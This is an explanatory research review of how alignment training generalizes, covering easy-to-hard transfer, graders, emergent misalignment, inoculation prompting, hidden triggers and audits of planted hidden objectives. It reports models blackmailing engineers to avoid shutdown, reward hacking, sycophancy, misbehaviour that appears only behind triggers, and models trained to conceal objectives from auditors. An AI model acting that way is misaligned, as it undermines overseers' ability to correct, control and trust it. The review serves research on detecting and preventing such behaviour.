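Researchers can rank questions by difficulty using school grade, the number of reasoning steps, the share of people who solve them, or a model's loss, which is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) compared seven measures and found that most correlated only weakly with one another.

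*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) ranked questions by difficulty, using the answers of more than 4,000 language models per dataset. It used a formula from educational testing in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The number of reasoning steps had a rank correlation of 0.49 with difficulty measured this way on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, but −0.08 on MATH, a set of competition problems.

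The result can depend on how difficulty is measured. If a measure is unrelated to how difficult questions are for the model, the "easy" and "hard" groups will contain the same mix of questions, and the PGR will be close to 1 without any transfer from easy to hard. Hase and colleagues checked for this and found that accuracy fell on harder questions for almost every measure, but the groups could still overlap considerably. Human measures matter for oversight because they indicate what people can supervise. The safest test questions would be hard by both human and model measures.

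### Early results for solvers

Hase and colleagues mostly put eight or ten solved examples in the prompt of Llama 2 70B, without changing its weights. The table shows their results on hard questions.

| Questions | Hardness measure | PGR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | School grade | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
| School science | Expert rating | 0.98 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
| School science | Cognitive skill required | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
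| Science and mathematics | High school or college | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
| General knowledge | Reasoning steps | 0.72 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
| Grade-school mathematics | Reasoning steps | 0.79 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

The paper's main claim is that easy data recovers 70% to 100% of the gain. This is well supported for school science, but the intervals for the other results are so wide that the true share could be far lower. Recovery also declined as the difficulty gap between training and test questions grew. On college questions, the PGR was 74% with 8th-grade examples and 57% with 3rd-grade examples.

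Ten examples can't teach a model college physics, so Hase and colleagues think the examples draw out knowledge it already has. They can't rule out that some test questions were in the model's training text. They also found that easy data can beat hard data when experts mislabel hard questions more often. In one test on the college questions, easy data was the better choice once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong.

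Kordi and colleagues dispute how well training on easy tasks transfers to hard ones. They split each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest at neighbouring levels and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, until some models did worse than before training. They suspect that earlier studies overestimated transfer because they used human measures of difficulty and split the data into broad levels.

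The two studies are not directly comparable. Kordi and colleagues report gains over the untrained model, not the share of the gain from hard data that easy data recovers. On school science, training on questions of any difficulty brought almost no improvement, so there was little gain to recover. Their models had also been trained to follow instructions beforehand, and fine-tuning may have disrupted some of that training. But training on hard questions often did help on other hard questions, so at least part of the decline as the difficulty gap between training and test questions widens seems real. The decline also fits the drop from 74% to 57% that Hase and colleagues found.

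### A grader trained on easier mathematics

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues proposed relying on the grader, rather than the solver, to generalize from easy problems to hard ones. The MATH benchmark sorts its problems by difficulty into five levels. Sun and colleagues trained both the solver and the grader on levels 1 to 3, then used the grader to score solutions to level 4 and 5 problems. Their graders included process reward models, which predict whether each step of a solution is correct, and outcome reward models, which predict whether the whole solution is correct.

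The grader worked well for choosing among finished solutions. A 34-billion-parameter solver reached 52.5% on the test set when the grader scored 1,024 attempts per problem. A majority vote over 256 attempts reached 43.4% or 46.0%, depending on the training data. These figures cover all five difficulty levels, but the grader's advantage over majority voting was larger on the hard levels.

Using the grader's scores as a reward brought much smaller gains on hard problems. The table shows the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter solver that was first trained to imitate solutions by either GPT-4 or ChatGPT.

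| Solutions imitated | Further training | Levels 1–3 | Levels 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| GPT-4 | Easy problems, rewards from known answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| GPT-4 | All problems, with the grader | 45.4% | 14.9% |
| ChatGPT | None | 44.1% | 14.9% |
| ChatGPT | Easy problems, rewards from known answers | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| ChatGPT | All problems, with the grader | 53.8% | 16.0% |

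The test set has about 262 hard problems, so the gains from reinforcement learning with the grader amount to seven more problems solved in one case and three in the other. With another algorithm, direct preference optimization, adding hard problems scored by the grader reduced accuracy on levels 4 and 5 from 16.0% to 10.7%. The researchers also picked the best version of each model using validation problems from all five levels, which requires correct answers to hard problems. The study is therefore good evidence that a grader can help select solutions to harder problems, but weak evidence that it can train a solver on them.

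### Why a grader may transfer better

One of Sun and colleagues' examples shows how a grader can help. In a regular polygon, each interior angle is 6.5 times as large as each exterior angle, and the solver has to find the number of sides, n. The interior angles add up to (n − 2) × 180° and the exterior angles to 360°. This gives

(n − 2) × 180 = 6.5 × 360

so n − 2 = 13 and n = 15.

The solver correctly answered 15 in 94 attempts but answered 0 in 132. In a typical wrong solution, it wrote 6.5(n − 2) = (n − 2) × 180, simplified this to 6.5 = 180 and concluded that no such polygon exists. A majority vote would choose 0. The grader's scores added up to 17.3 for the solutions that gave 15 and 0.03 for those that gave 0, so a vote weighted by these scores chose 15.

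The model had to think of comparing the two sums to solve the problem, but the grader could reject the wrong solution just by noticing that one equation doesn't follow from the rules for angles, which also come up in easier problems. *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (2025) makes the same argument with mazes. A model that has learned to find routes through small mazes may fail to find one through a larger maze, but checking a route works in much the same way at any size.

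This advantage depends on hard solutions consisting of familiar steps, and not too many of them. If a grader judges each step correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every step right in about 90% of five-step solutions but only 45% of 40-step ones. Graders can also misjudge unfamiliar steps. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (2025) proves, under its assumptions, that outcome reward models score common lines of reasoning above valid but unusual ones, so such a grader could reject a valid proof because its approach is unusual.

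### Later tests of graders

*ProcessBench* (2024) tests whether graders can find errors in solutions from four sets of mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. *Error Typing for Smarter Rewards* (2025) lists results for many graders, including the three below (F1 scores out of 100). The grader in the top row is a Qwen model fine-tuned on PRM800K, a set of human judgments about steps in MATH solutions. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes the fine-tuning.

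| Grader | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 |
| o1-mini, prompted to judge | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

The PRM800K grader scored 18.3 points lower on Omni-MATH than on MATH, while o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 6.5 points lower. o1-mini is generally a stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on easier problems. But *ProcessBench* also found that existing process reward models had more trouble with hard mathematics than prompted models did.

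Some graders handle harder problems better. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reports that a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model trained only on MATH outperformed a similar one on both olympiad-level sets, though it was slightly worse overall. Letting the grader reason before giving its verdict may also help. *Generative Verifiers* (2024) reports that this raised accuracy on MATH from 28% to 44.6% in an easy-to-hard test.

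A grader still needs some ability to solve the problems. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that on hard problems, graders below a certain level of solving ability all performed about equally badly. *Hard2Verify* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Three leading models judged the steps of their own solutions to open-ended mathematics problems, and their judgments were correct more often than the steps were. This is an easy standard to meet, though, because a grader that approved every step would already match the share of correct steps.

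### Reasoning models

Since 2025, much of the work on this question has used reinforcement learning, which seems to generalize to harder tasks better than imitation does. *Wan-R1* (2026) trained a video model only on easy mazes. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 97.0% on easy mazes and 57.2% on hard ones; after imitation, it scored 40.1% and 6.0%. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on smaller problems improved results on larger ones with every method except plain fine-tuning.

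Predicting the effects of actions can also help. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) trained a model to picture the result of each move in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. After training on puzzles with two boxes, the model solved 40% of those with four, compared with 2% for a model that only predicted moves. However, the model saw the true position after every five moves, and in several environments its advantage shrank when it had to plan without such feedback.

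Training tasks can also be too easy. *Chart-RL* (2026) found that training on easy questions about charts lowered scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, while training on hard ones raised them by 16.8% and 11.5%. Accuracy on the easy questions soon levelled off at around 90%. At that rate, all eight answers in a GRPO group are correct about 43% of the time, and the model learns nothing from those groups. But training only on hard tasks can also fail. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason, but Only With the Right Data* (2026) found in experiments that models generalized to complex problems after training on a mixture that included simple ones, but not after training on only very simple or only complex problems. Developers should therefore include tasks up to the limit of what people can label reliably.

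Easy tasks may also reward a strategy that works only because they are easy. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) studied problems with many valid answers, where a model can succeed by trying one input after another. If only one of 10ⁿ inputs is valid, that strategy almost never works. Adding such single-answer problems to the training made the model better at new problems, including ones with several valid answers. The paper attributes the improvement to a change in strategy, because the training scores did not suggest that the mixture was uniformly harder.

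### The step to superhuman tasks

The hard tasks in these experiments all have known answers. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not extend to questions that nobody can answer reliably, such as unsolved scientific problems. Most of the hard tasks are also larger or more difficult versions of the easy ones.

Going from easy tasks to alignment research would change the kind of task and not just its length, since choosing an experiment is different work from checking a calculation. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* found that even presenting the same procedure in a different form was a bigger obstacle than making the problem larger. According to *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025), process reward models also transfer to new domains less easily than outcome reward models, because each domain often needs its own definition of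 a step. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) suggests using scalable oversight to check whether an agent has generalized from its training tasks, but says it is unclear whether existing proposals work for research that is hard to supervise.

These experiments also measure whether a model can do the harder task, but a model that can do it may still have an incentive not to. In the drug analyses, for example, a model may have an incentive to drop patients with inconvenient results only where the statistician can't check.

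An experiment on this could vary size and temptation separately:

1. Build small and large analyses in which leaving out certain patients changes the conclusion. The experimenters know who these patients are.
2. In half of each size, give the model a reason to leave them out, such as a client who wants a clear result, and make the omission hard for reviewers to see.
3. Train one copy of the model on the small analyses without the temptation, using correct grades.
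4. Train another copy on all four types, also with correct grades, as a ceiling.
5. Count how often each copy, and the untrained model, leaves patients out of new analyses of each type.

Suppose the copy from step 3 leaves patients out of 5% of the large analyses without the temptation and 30% of those with it. The 5% are probably honest mistakes, and the other 25 percentage points are misconduct that training on easy tasks failed to prevent. If the temptation also raises the rate in small analyses, size is not the main problem. The experimenters could repeat the test on a different kind of task, such as choosing which of ten experiments to run when one of them would make the model's earlier results look better.

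## Finding out what else training teaches

Training a model on one task can change how it behaves on others that seem unrelated. Rewarding a model for honest drug analyses may also make it more honest about its own mistakes, or give it an unwanted habit. On tasks that nobody can grade, the model's behavior depends on what it learned from other tasks, so developers need to know what else the model learns from training.

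### The case for trusting generalization

An argument that good behaviour will carry over needs three premises:

1. Pretrained models already represent what people want, because they have learned from a vast amount of human writing.
2. Later training mostly selects among behaviours a model already has, so a small number of examples can be enough.
3. The simplest behaviour that fits a set of good examples is the one the developers intended.

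If all three premises hold, developers can train a model on work they understand and expect it to behave well on work they don't. The weak-to-strong experiments support the first premise, at least for matters of fact, since student models often gave correct answers after training on poor labels. The other two premises are about how a model behaves, so testing them requires training a model in one situation and observing it in others.

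### Teaching conduct with a few examples

The most encouraging results come from Anthropic's work on agentic misalignment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes fictional dilemmas in which models from several developers took harmful actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. The rate reached 96% in older models, according to CalcSnippets' *Anthropic Says It Taught Claude Why Misalignment Is Wrong* (2026).

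Good conduct in conversation did not carry over to these situations by itself. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* explains that the company's earlier alignment training had been sufficient for models used mostly for chat, but not for agents that use tools. When Anthropic then ran a small version of its training on a smaller model, concentrating on alignment data, the misalignment rate fell only slightly and levelled off early.

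Targeted data worked much better. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike says his team added some examples to imitate, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate was essentially zero. This supports the second premise, since it took so little to change the behaviour. Leike adds that it would be about as easy to make an equally capable but evil version of Claude.

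It is less clear how far the good behaviour spread. In some experiments, Anthropic trained Claude on examples of resisting temptation in scenarios similar to the evaluation. A model can do well on a test that resembles its training without learning a general principle. Anthropic concluded that the reasons in such examples matter more than the actions. CalcSnippets lists reductions from 22% to 15% to 3%, and from 65% to 19%, among the reported results.

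A toy experiment by Anthropic shows why reasons might matter. Researchers trained models on different specifications, documents that set out values and the reasons for them, then fine-tuned the models on identical examples of preferences about cheese. The models learned different values from the same examples, depending on their specification, and applied them to political opinions and to choices in art, literature and transport. Models trained only on a specification generalized less well than models also trained on the cheese examples.

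This result is encouraging for steering but counts against the third premise. The same examples were consistent with at least two values, and the model's earlier training determined which one it learned.

### Misbehaviour that spreads

In 2025, Betley and others discovered emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow flawed task leads to broadly harmful behaviour. The discovery was accidental, according to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026). They fine-tuned models on examples in which the assistant always answered coding requests with insecure code, without being asked to and without warning the user.

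The models then misbehaved on questions that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that they praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, dropped to 47.4%. The effects were strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Training on secure code did not have these effects. Neither did training on insecure code that users had requested for educational purposes, at least on the original tests. This suggests that the models learned less from the code itself than from what it implied about an assistant who would write it without being asked.

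The same thing can happen in realistic training. MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic reported in 2025 that learning to hack rewards during production reinforcement learning made a model more broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues note that the model remained misaligned in some contexts after further training on human feedback.

Harmless examples can have similar effects, which weakens the defense of the third premise that these examples were bad ones. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos. This also led to emergent misalignment, while training on popular tastes did not.

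Even flawless examples can teach the wrong rule. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a different paper with the main title *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model on conversations in which a user proposes a solution to a mathematics problem. The user was always right, and the model learned to say so before solving the problem. It then also agreed with users who were wrong. The rule "agree with the user" fits these examples as well as "check the answer" does, and it is simpler.

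In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) looked for such side effects by training three models towards 24 traits, one at a time, and measuring how the other traits changed. Training towards several traits that sound harmless or good made all three models worse in other ways. The changes below come from training on 50 examples and are measured in standard deviations.

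| Trait trained | Side effect | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Claiming to be sentient | More self-preservation | +1.10 |
| Cooperation | More help with requests to harm people | +0.84 |
| Willingness to take risks | More help with requests to harm people | +0.65 |
| Duty-based ethics | More self-preservation | +0.57 |
| Virtue ethics | More spitefulness | +0.56 |

Hunter and colleagues trained each combination only once, and their examples may have contained hints of traits other than the intended one, so the individual numbers are uncertain. The results still give reason to doubt that training for a good trait has only good effects.

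### How robust the effects are

Emergent misalignment is also less stable than the first reports suggested. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that it depended heavily on seemingly minor features of the training data. A few good examples appeared to reverse it almost immediately, but mostly because of differences in response length. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that identical training on insecure code made some pretraining checkpoints of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer.

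Part of the difficulty is measuring misalignment. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies reuse a small set of questions, and that results depend on the questions, the judge and the threshold for calling an answer misaligned. They tested eight models and 13 training datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. A model that has become less capable can also appear misaligned.

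Some of the change may have little to do with what the training data contains. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on code and measured how often it gave unsafe responses to attack prompts. The rate rose from 40.8% to 45.4% after training on insecure code, and to 47.9% after training on secure code. Hunter and colleagues found a possible explanation. Their fine-tuned models tended to change in the same ways whatever the target trait was, and for Qwen3.5-9B these changes pointed back towards the model as it was before it was trained as an assistant. Further training may therefore undo some of the behavior that developers added last.

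### Traits carried by unrelated data

A model can also learn things that seem unrelated to its training examples. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how Cloud and others showed this in 2025. They told one model that it was obsessed with cats, then had it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A second model trained on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for cats too, although the data never mentioned them. Cloud and others found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller Qwen model.

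Wang and colleagues measured how strong the effect can be, using data that people and language models had screened for any connection to the target. After training on 8,747 examples, Qwen3-14B named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader 98.4% of the time, up from 9.4%. Neither a keyword search nor a GPT-4o judge found anything suspicious in the data.

In any pipeline that trains one model on another's output, as weak-to-strong training does, a teacher with an undesirable trait could pass it on through work that reviewers had read and approved. Researchers don't yet know how general this risk is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap form of fine-tuning that adds a small set of trainable weights to a model. The Reagan experiment used LoRA. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the results on GPT models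 can't show whether the effect depends on LoRA.

### Training as a choice of character

The leading explanation of emergent misalignment is that training changes which character the model plays. According to the "persona selection model" of Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), as Hunter and colleagues summarize it, a model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and later training makes some of them more likely to become the assistant's identity. This is a specific version of the second premise.

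A calculation with invented numbers shows how training on a narrow task could have a broad effect. Suppose a model starts with a 99% probability that the assistant is helpful and a 1% probability that it is malicious. A helpful assistant would write unrequested insecure code 5% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by 10, so the probability of malice rises to about 50% after two examples and 99% after four. A malicious assistant would also give bad medical advice, so that behaviour becomes more likely even though it isn't in the training data. Real training doesn't calculate these odds, but according to the character account, it has a similar effect.

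Interpretability research offers some direct evidence. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into simpler features. The feature that most effectively made the model misaligned activated strongly on quotations from morally questionable characters. It also activated on "persona jailbreaks", prompts meant to bypass a model's safety training by telling it to play someone else. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature.

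*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) examined four open-weight models. Training that made the models misaligned strengthened features related to jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened features related to safety and the assistant's identity. Strengthening individual features made aligned models misbehave up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them in misaligned models brought the rate back close to normal. The researchers searched a million web documents for the source of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

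These findings complicate the first premise. Pretraining gives a model a picture of what people want, but also detailed pictures of characters who want something else, and later training can bring out either.

The character account is still incomplete. *An Emergent Mirage* found only limited evidence of stable internal signs of misalignment. Hunter and colleagues tested whether traits go together in models as they do in people, and the human pattern had a correlation of about 0.32 with the measured side effects of training. In people, cooperation goes with agreeableness, but training models to cooperate made them less agreeable and less caring towards users. Training the same trait through examples and through reinforcement learning also had different side effects, which a simple choice between characters would not explain.

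### Inoculation prompting

If a model misbehaves broadly because its examples imply a bad character, developers might prevent this by giving it another explanation for the examples. Inoculation prompting does so by asking for the bad behaviour during training. For a set of coding solutions that cheat on their tests, it works as follows:

1. Write several instructions that request the unwanted behaviour, for example by asking for code that passes the visible test but gives wrong results for anything else.
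2. Give each instruction to the untrained model and see which one makes it cheat most often.
3. Add that instruction to the training prompts, leaving the responses unchanged.
4. Fine-tune the model on the result.
5. Use the model without the instruction.

In the invented calculation, a helpful assistant who is asked for insecure code might write it 50% of the time, just as a malicious one would. The examples then say nothing about which character the assistant is, so the odds don't change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) puts this in terms of the reward implied by the training data. For a response y to a prompt x, the instruction reduces that reward by β × A, where

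A = log π₀(y | x, with instruction) − log π₀(y | x, without instruction)

π₀ is the model before training and β is a scaling constant. If the instruction raises the probability of a cheating answer from 1% to 50%, A is log 50, or about 3.9. If the data would raise that probability to 60%, training has to make the answer 60 times as likely without the instruction but only 1.2 times as likely with it, so the model has much less to learn when the instruction is present.

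Tan and colleagues first tested the method by training GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" during training, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, containing insecure code, reward hacking and unpopular tastes. This almost eliminated the broad misalignment in all three cases, but the models kept their narrow habits. For example, the model trained on insecure code still wrote insecure code. Similar instructions that didn't mention the bad behaviour had no such effect.

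Wichers and colleagues targeted the narrow habits themselves in four settings. In one, they trained a small Qwen model entirely on solutions that cheated on a visible test. With two of the four inoculation instructions they tried, the model solved more problems correctly than it had before training. It apparently learned how to write code and follow instructions from the cheating solutions without learning to cheat as much. In the other three settings, inoculation reduced sycophancy, toxic replies and reliance on a misleading cue in restaurant reviews.

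The second step, choosing the instruction that brings out the behaviour most strongly, was a useful guide in four of five cases, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. It failed for the Qwen model because none of the instructions made that model cheat before training. Small differences in wording can also matter. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced sycophancy much more than "Respond as if the above solution is correct".

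Both papers tested only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates fixed responses. Dubiński and colleagues say that Anthropic has used inoculation in production reinforcement learning.

### Misalignment behind a trigger

The inoculated model can still learn the behaviour and show it when prompts resemble its training. Dubiński and colleagues found this with inoculation, with mixing good examples among the bad ones, and with training on good examples afterwards.

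In the mixing experiment, the researchers combined insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They then asked the usual unrelated questions, either alone or with an instruction to format the answer as a Python string. The table shows how often answers were misaligned.

| Model | Insecure code in training | Plain question | Python format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
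| GPT-4o | 90% | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | under 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only plain questions, without the trigger or coding cues, would have approved all of these models. For GPT-4o, reducing the share of insecure code in the training data from 90% to 20% barely reduced misalignment when the trigger was present. Models trained on insecure code remained misaligned on prompts with coding cues even after training on 10,000 good examples.

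The triggers can look harmless. In another experiment, GPT-4o was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. It gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned a fishing trip. After inoculation, prompts with the same form as the inoculation instruction could bring the misalignment back, even if they meant the opposite. Training on the model's own responses, or on responses that included reasoning, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

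Other researchers have tried to limit these triggers. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) mixes in some clean examples without the instruction. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in all 36 comparisons, and clearly in 33. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) replaces the instruction with a newly trained word that users can't easily reproduce by typing. It worked against reward hacking on two of three models but failed on two other tasks. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) applies a similar method earlier in training, but this left models sensitive to related words. Misalignment rose from 0.21 to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, and to 0.51 when it mentioned quarantine.

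Developers could search for remaining triggers before release. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that the strongest triggers produce internal activations close to those the original instruction produces, and that this similarity predicted triggers better than their wording did.

### Attempts at prediction

Researchers noticed most of these effects only after training. In 2026, several groups tried to predict them. Hunter and colleagues used the same data to compare many methods of predicting the side effects of training on examples. The numbers are rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means no relation.

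| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same training on other models | 0.71 |
| Telling the same model to show the trait | 0.58 |
| Average side effects of training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Training on neutral examples | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts | about 0.35 |
| The model's forecasts about itself | 0.24 |

The best method requires first doing the training on another model. The method in the third row ignores which trait the developers are training, yet it does as well as asking the model to act the trait out. A high correlation in the other rows may therefore reflect changes that almost any training would cause. When models only had to predict whether a trait would go up, go down or stay the same, they were right 60% of the time about themselves, and Claude was right 64% of the time.

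In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) predicted, before any training, how training a model on one value would affect others. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, trained a separate model on each of 49 of them, and measured the effect on the rest. The similarity between descriptions of two values barely predicted the effect, with a correlation of 0.05. Comparing the model's activations when it applied each value gave a correlation of 0.45, and the best possible score for a method of this kind was about 0.89. Developers who choose values by discussing a written list would therefore learn little from the wording about how the values interact in training.

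Wang and colleagues tried to predict which traits unrelated data can carry. They averaged an untrained model's activations on the data, then added this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
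| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method gave some warning in three cases but badly underestimated the largest change, and it got the direction wrong for New York. The researchers tried several strengths for the added activations and used the best result, which may overstate the method's accuracy in practice.

The most precise predictions cover the narrowest question. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, trained five models to give unsafe advice in one field, then counted unsafe answers in others. The two rates followed a simple rule:

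Φ⁻¹(rate in the new field) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained field)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. In a made-up example with α = −1 and β = 0.5, a model that gives unsafe answers to half of all medical questions would also give them to 16% of questions about home repairs. If it gave unsafe answers to 98% of medical questions, it would give them to about half of the home repair questions.

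For a model left out of the fit, this rule explained a median of 67% of the variation in unsafe advice and 94% in sycophancy. Changing the learning rate or training length mostly moved models along the same line, so it reduced spillover only by weakening what the model learned. Training only the last three layers made the line flatter than training only the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. This could let developers teach a narrow skill with less spillover, though it made no difference for sycophancy. To use the rule, developers must first train several models, and they must already know which behaviour to look for and in which field.

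*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers the more general guideline that behaviour spreads less if the model learns it in a context far from its default character. Researchers can use this to rank training contexts, but not to predict how far a behaviour will spread.

### Steering by trial and error

Nobody can yet predict generalization well, but developers can often steer it with little effort through trial and error. Anthropic found that its models resorted to blackmail, made training data to prevent it and tested the models again. Inoculation depends less on knowing the exact problem, since one general instruction about malice worked on three datasets, and Tan and colleagues disabled a hidden trigger with an instruction that mentioned only "an unusual token". But someone still had to suspect that the data contained a problem and check the result.

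That last step is missing in the case the 2023 plan was meant for, where people can't follow a model's work and might never notice the side effect that needs correcting. Leike acknowledges that alignment is still on "easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce. The third premise would have to hold without people being able to check the work, and it has the weakest support of the three, since a model learned to flatter its users even from correct answers.

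For now, the predictions are good enough to help developers decide what to test, but not to replace the tests. Before a large training run, they could do the following:

1. Train a cheaper model on the same data, using the same method. Results from reinforcement learning are a poor guide to imitation, and the reverse.
2. Train a second copy on neutral data, to see which changes would have happened anyway.
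3. Compare both with the original model on a wide range of traits, including ones that seem unrelated to the data.
4. Repeat the tests with prompts that resemble the training data. After training on drug analyses, this could mean asking for personal advice in the format of a clinical report.
5. If a bad trait appears, inoculate against it while keeping some clean examples, then test again with new prompts.

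## Auditing models with planted objectives

Developers can test a model for side effects they anticipate, but it may also have undesired goals that nobody thought to test for. An alignment audit is a structured search for such goals. If the auditors find nothing, they can't tell from that result alone whether the model is sound or they missed something.

Researchers plant a hidden goal or habit in a model and score auditors on whether they find it. For instance, they could train a model to leave patients with unfavorable results out of a drug analysis, but only when the request names a sponsor.

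The higher the auditors' score, the stronger the evidence a clean report provides. Suppose 5% of models have a hidden objective and the auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 80% of those models, a clean report lowers the chance that a model has a hidden objective from 5% to about 1%. If they catch 20%, it lowers the chance only to about 4%.

### A hidden objective and four teams

Marks and others ran the best-known test of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). According to *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025), Marks and others trained a misaligned model using a reward model with exploitable flaws. The planted objective was to get high scores from reward models, even where those scores rested on a flaw. If a reward model scored answers with charts too highly, for example, a model with this objective would add charts whether or not they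 helped. Reward hacking might develop into such an objective if a model came to pursue reward for its own sake.

Marks and others then trained the model to conceal the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams audited the model without knowing the objective, and that three found it.

Some of the tools work because a model trained not to reveal information as an assistant may still reveal it in another role. In user persona sampling, which Marks and others introduced, auditors have the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. In text completion, they remove the conversation format and have the model continue raw text. Auditors can also use prefilling, in which they write the opening words of the model's answer and let it finish the sentence.

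The result was encouraging, but it came from one model and four teams. Human auditors also can't repeat a test once they know the answer. The teams had no models without a planted objective to examine for comparison, so the game could not measure false alarms.

### Reading a model's activations

Other tools examine the model's internals. A language model represents each token of text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Single numbers are hard to interpret because each contributes to many concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary:

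h ≈ D × z

Here h is the list of activations, each column of D is the direction of one feature, and z gives the strength of each feature. Training makes the rebuilt activations as close as possible to the originals while keeping most entries of z at zero.

Suppose the activations were two numbers, (3, 4), and the dictionary held the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild the activations from 3 units of the first direction and 4 of the second, or from 5 units of the third alone. Because the number of active features is limited, it tends to use the third. If that direction is active whenever the text concerns, for example, kidneys, an auditor can interpret it as a feature for that topic.

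Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, used dictionaries of 65,536 features for activations of about 4,000 numbers. Auditors can read a feature as follows:

1. Collect the passages in which the feature is most active.
2. Have a language model describe what they have in common.
3. Check whether the description predicts the feature's activity in new passages.
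4. Add or subtract the feature's direction while the model writes, and see whether its behaviour changes as the description implies.

The description of a feature is only a hypothesis until it passes the last two steps. For example, a feature that seems to represent dishonesty might respond only to the word "lie".

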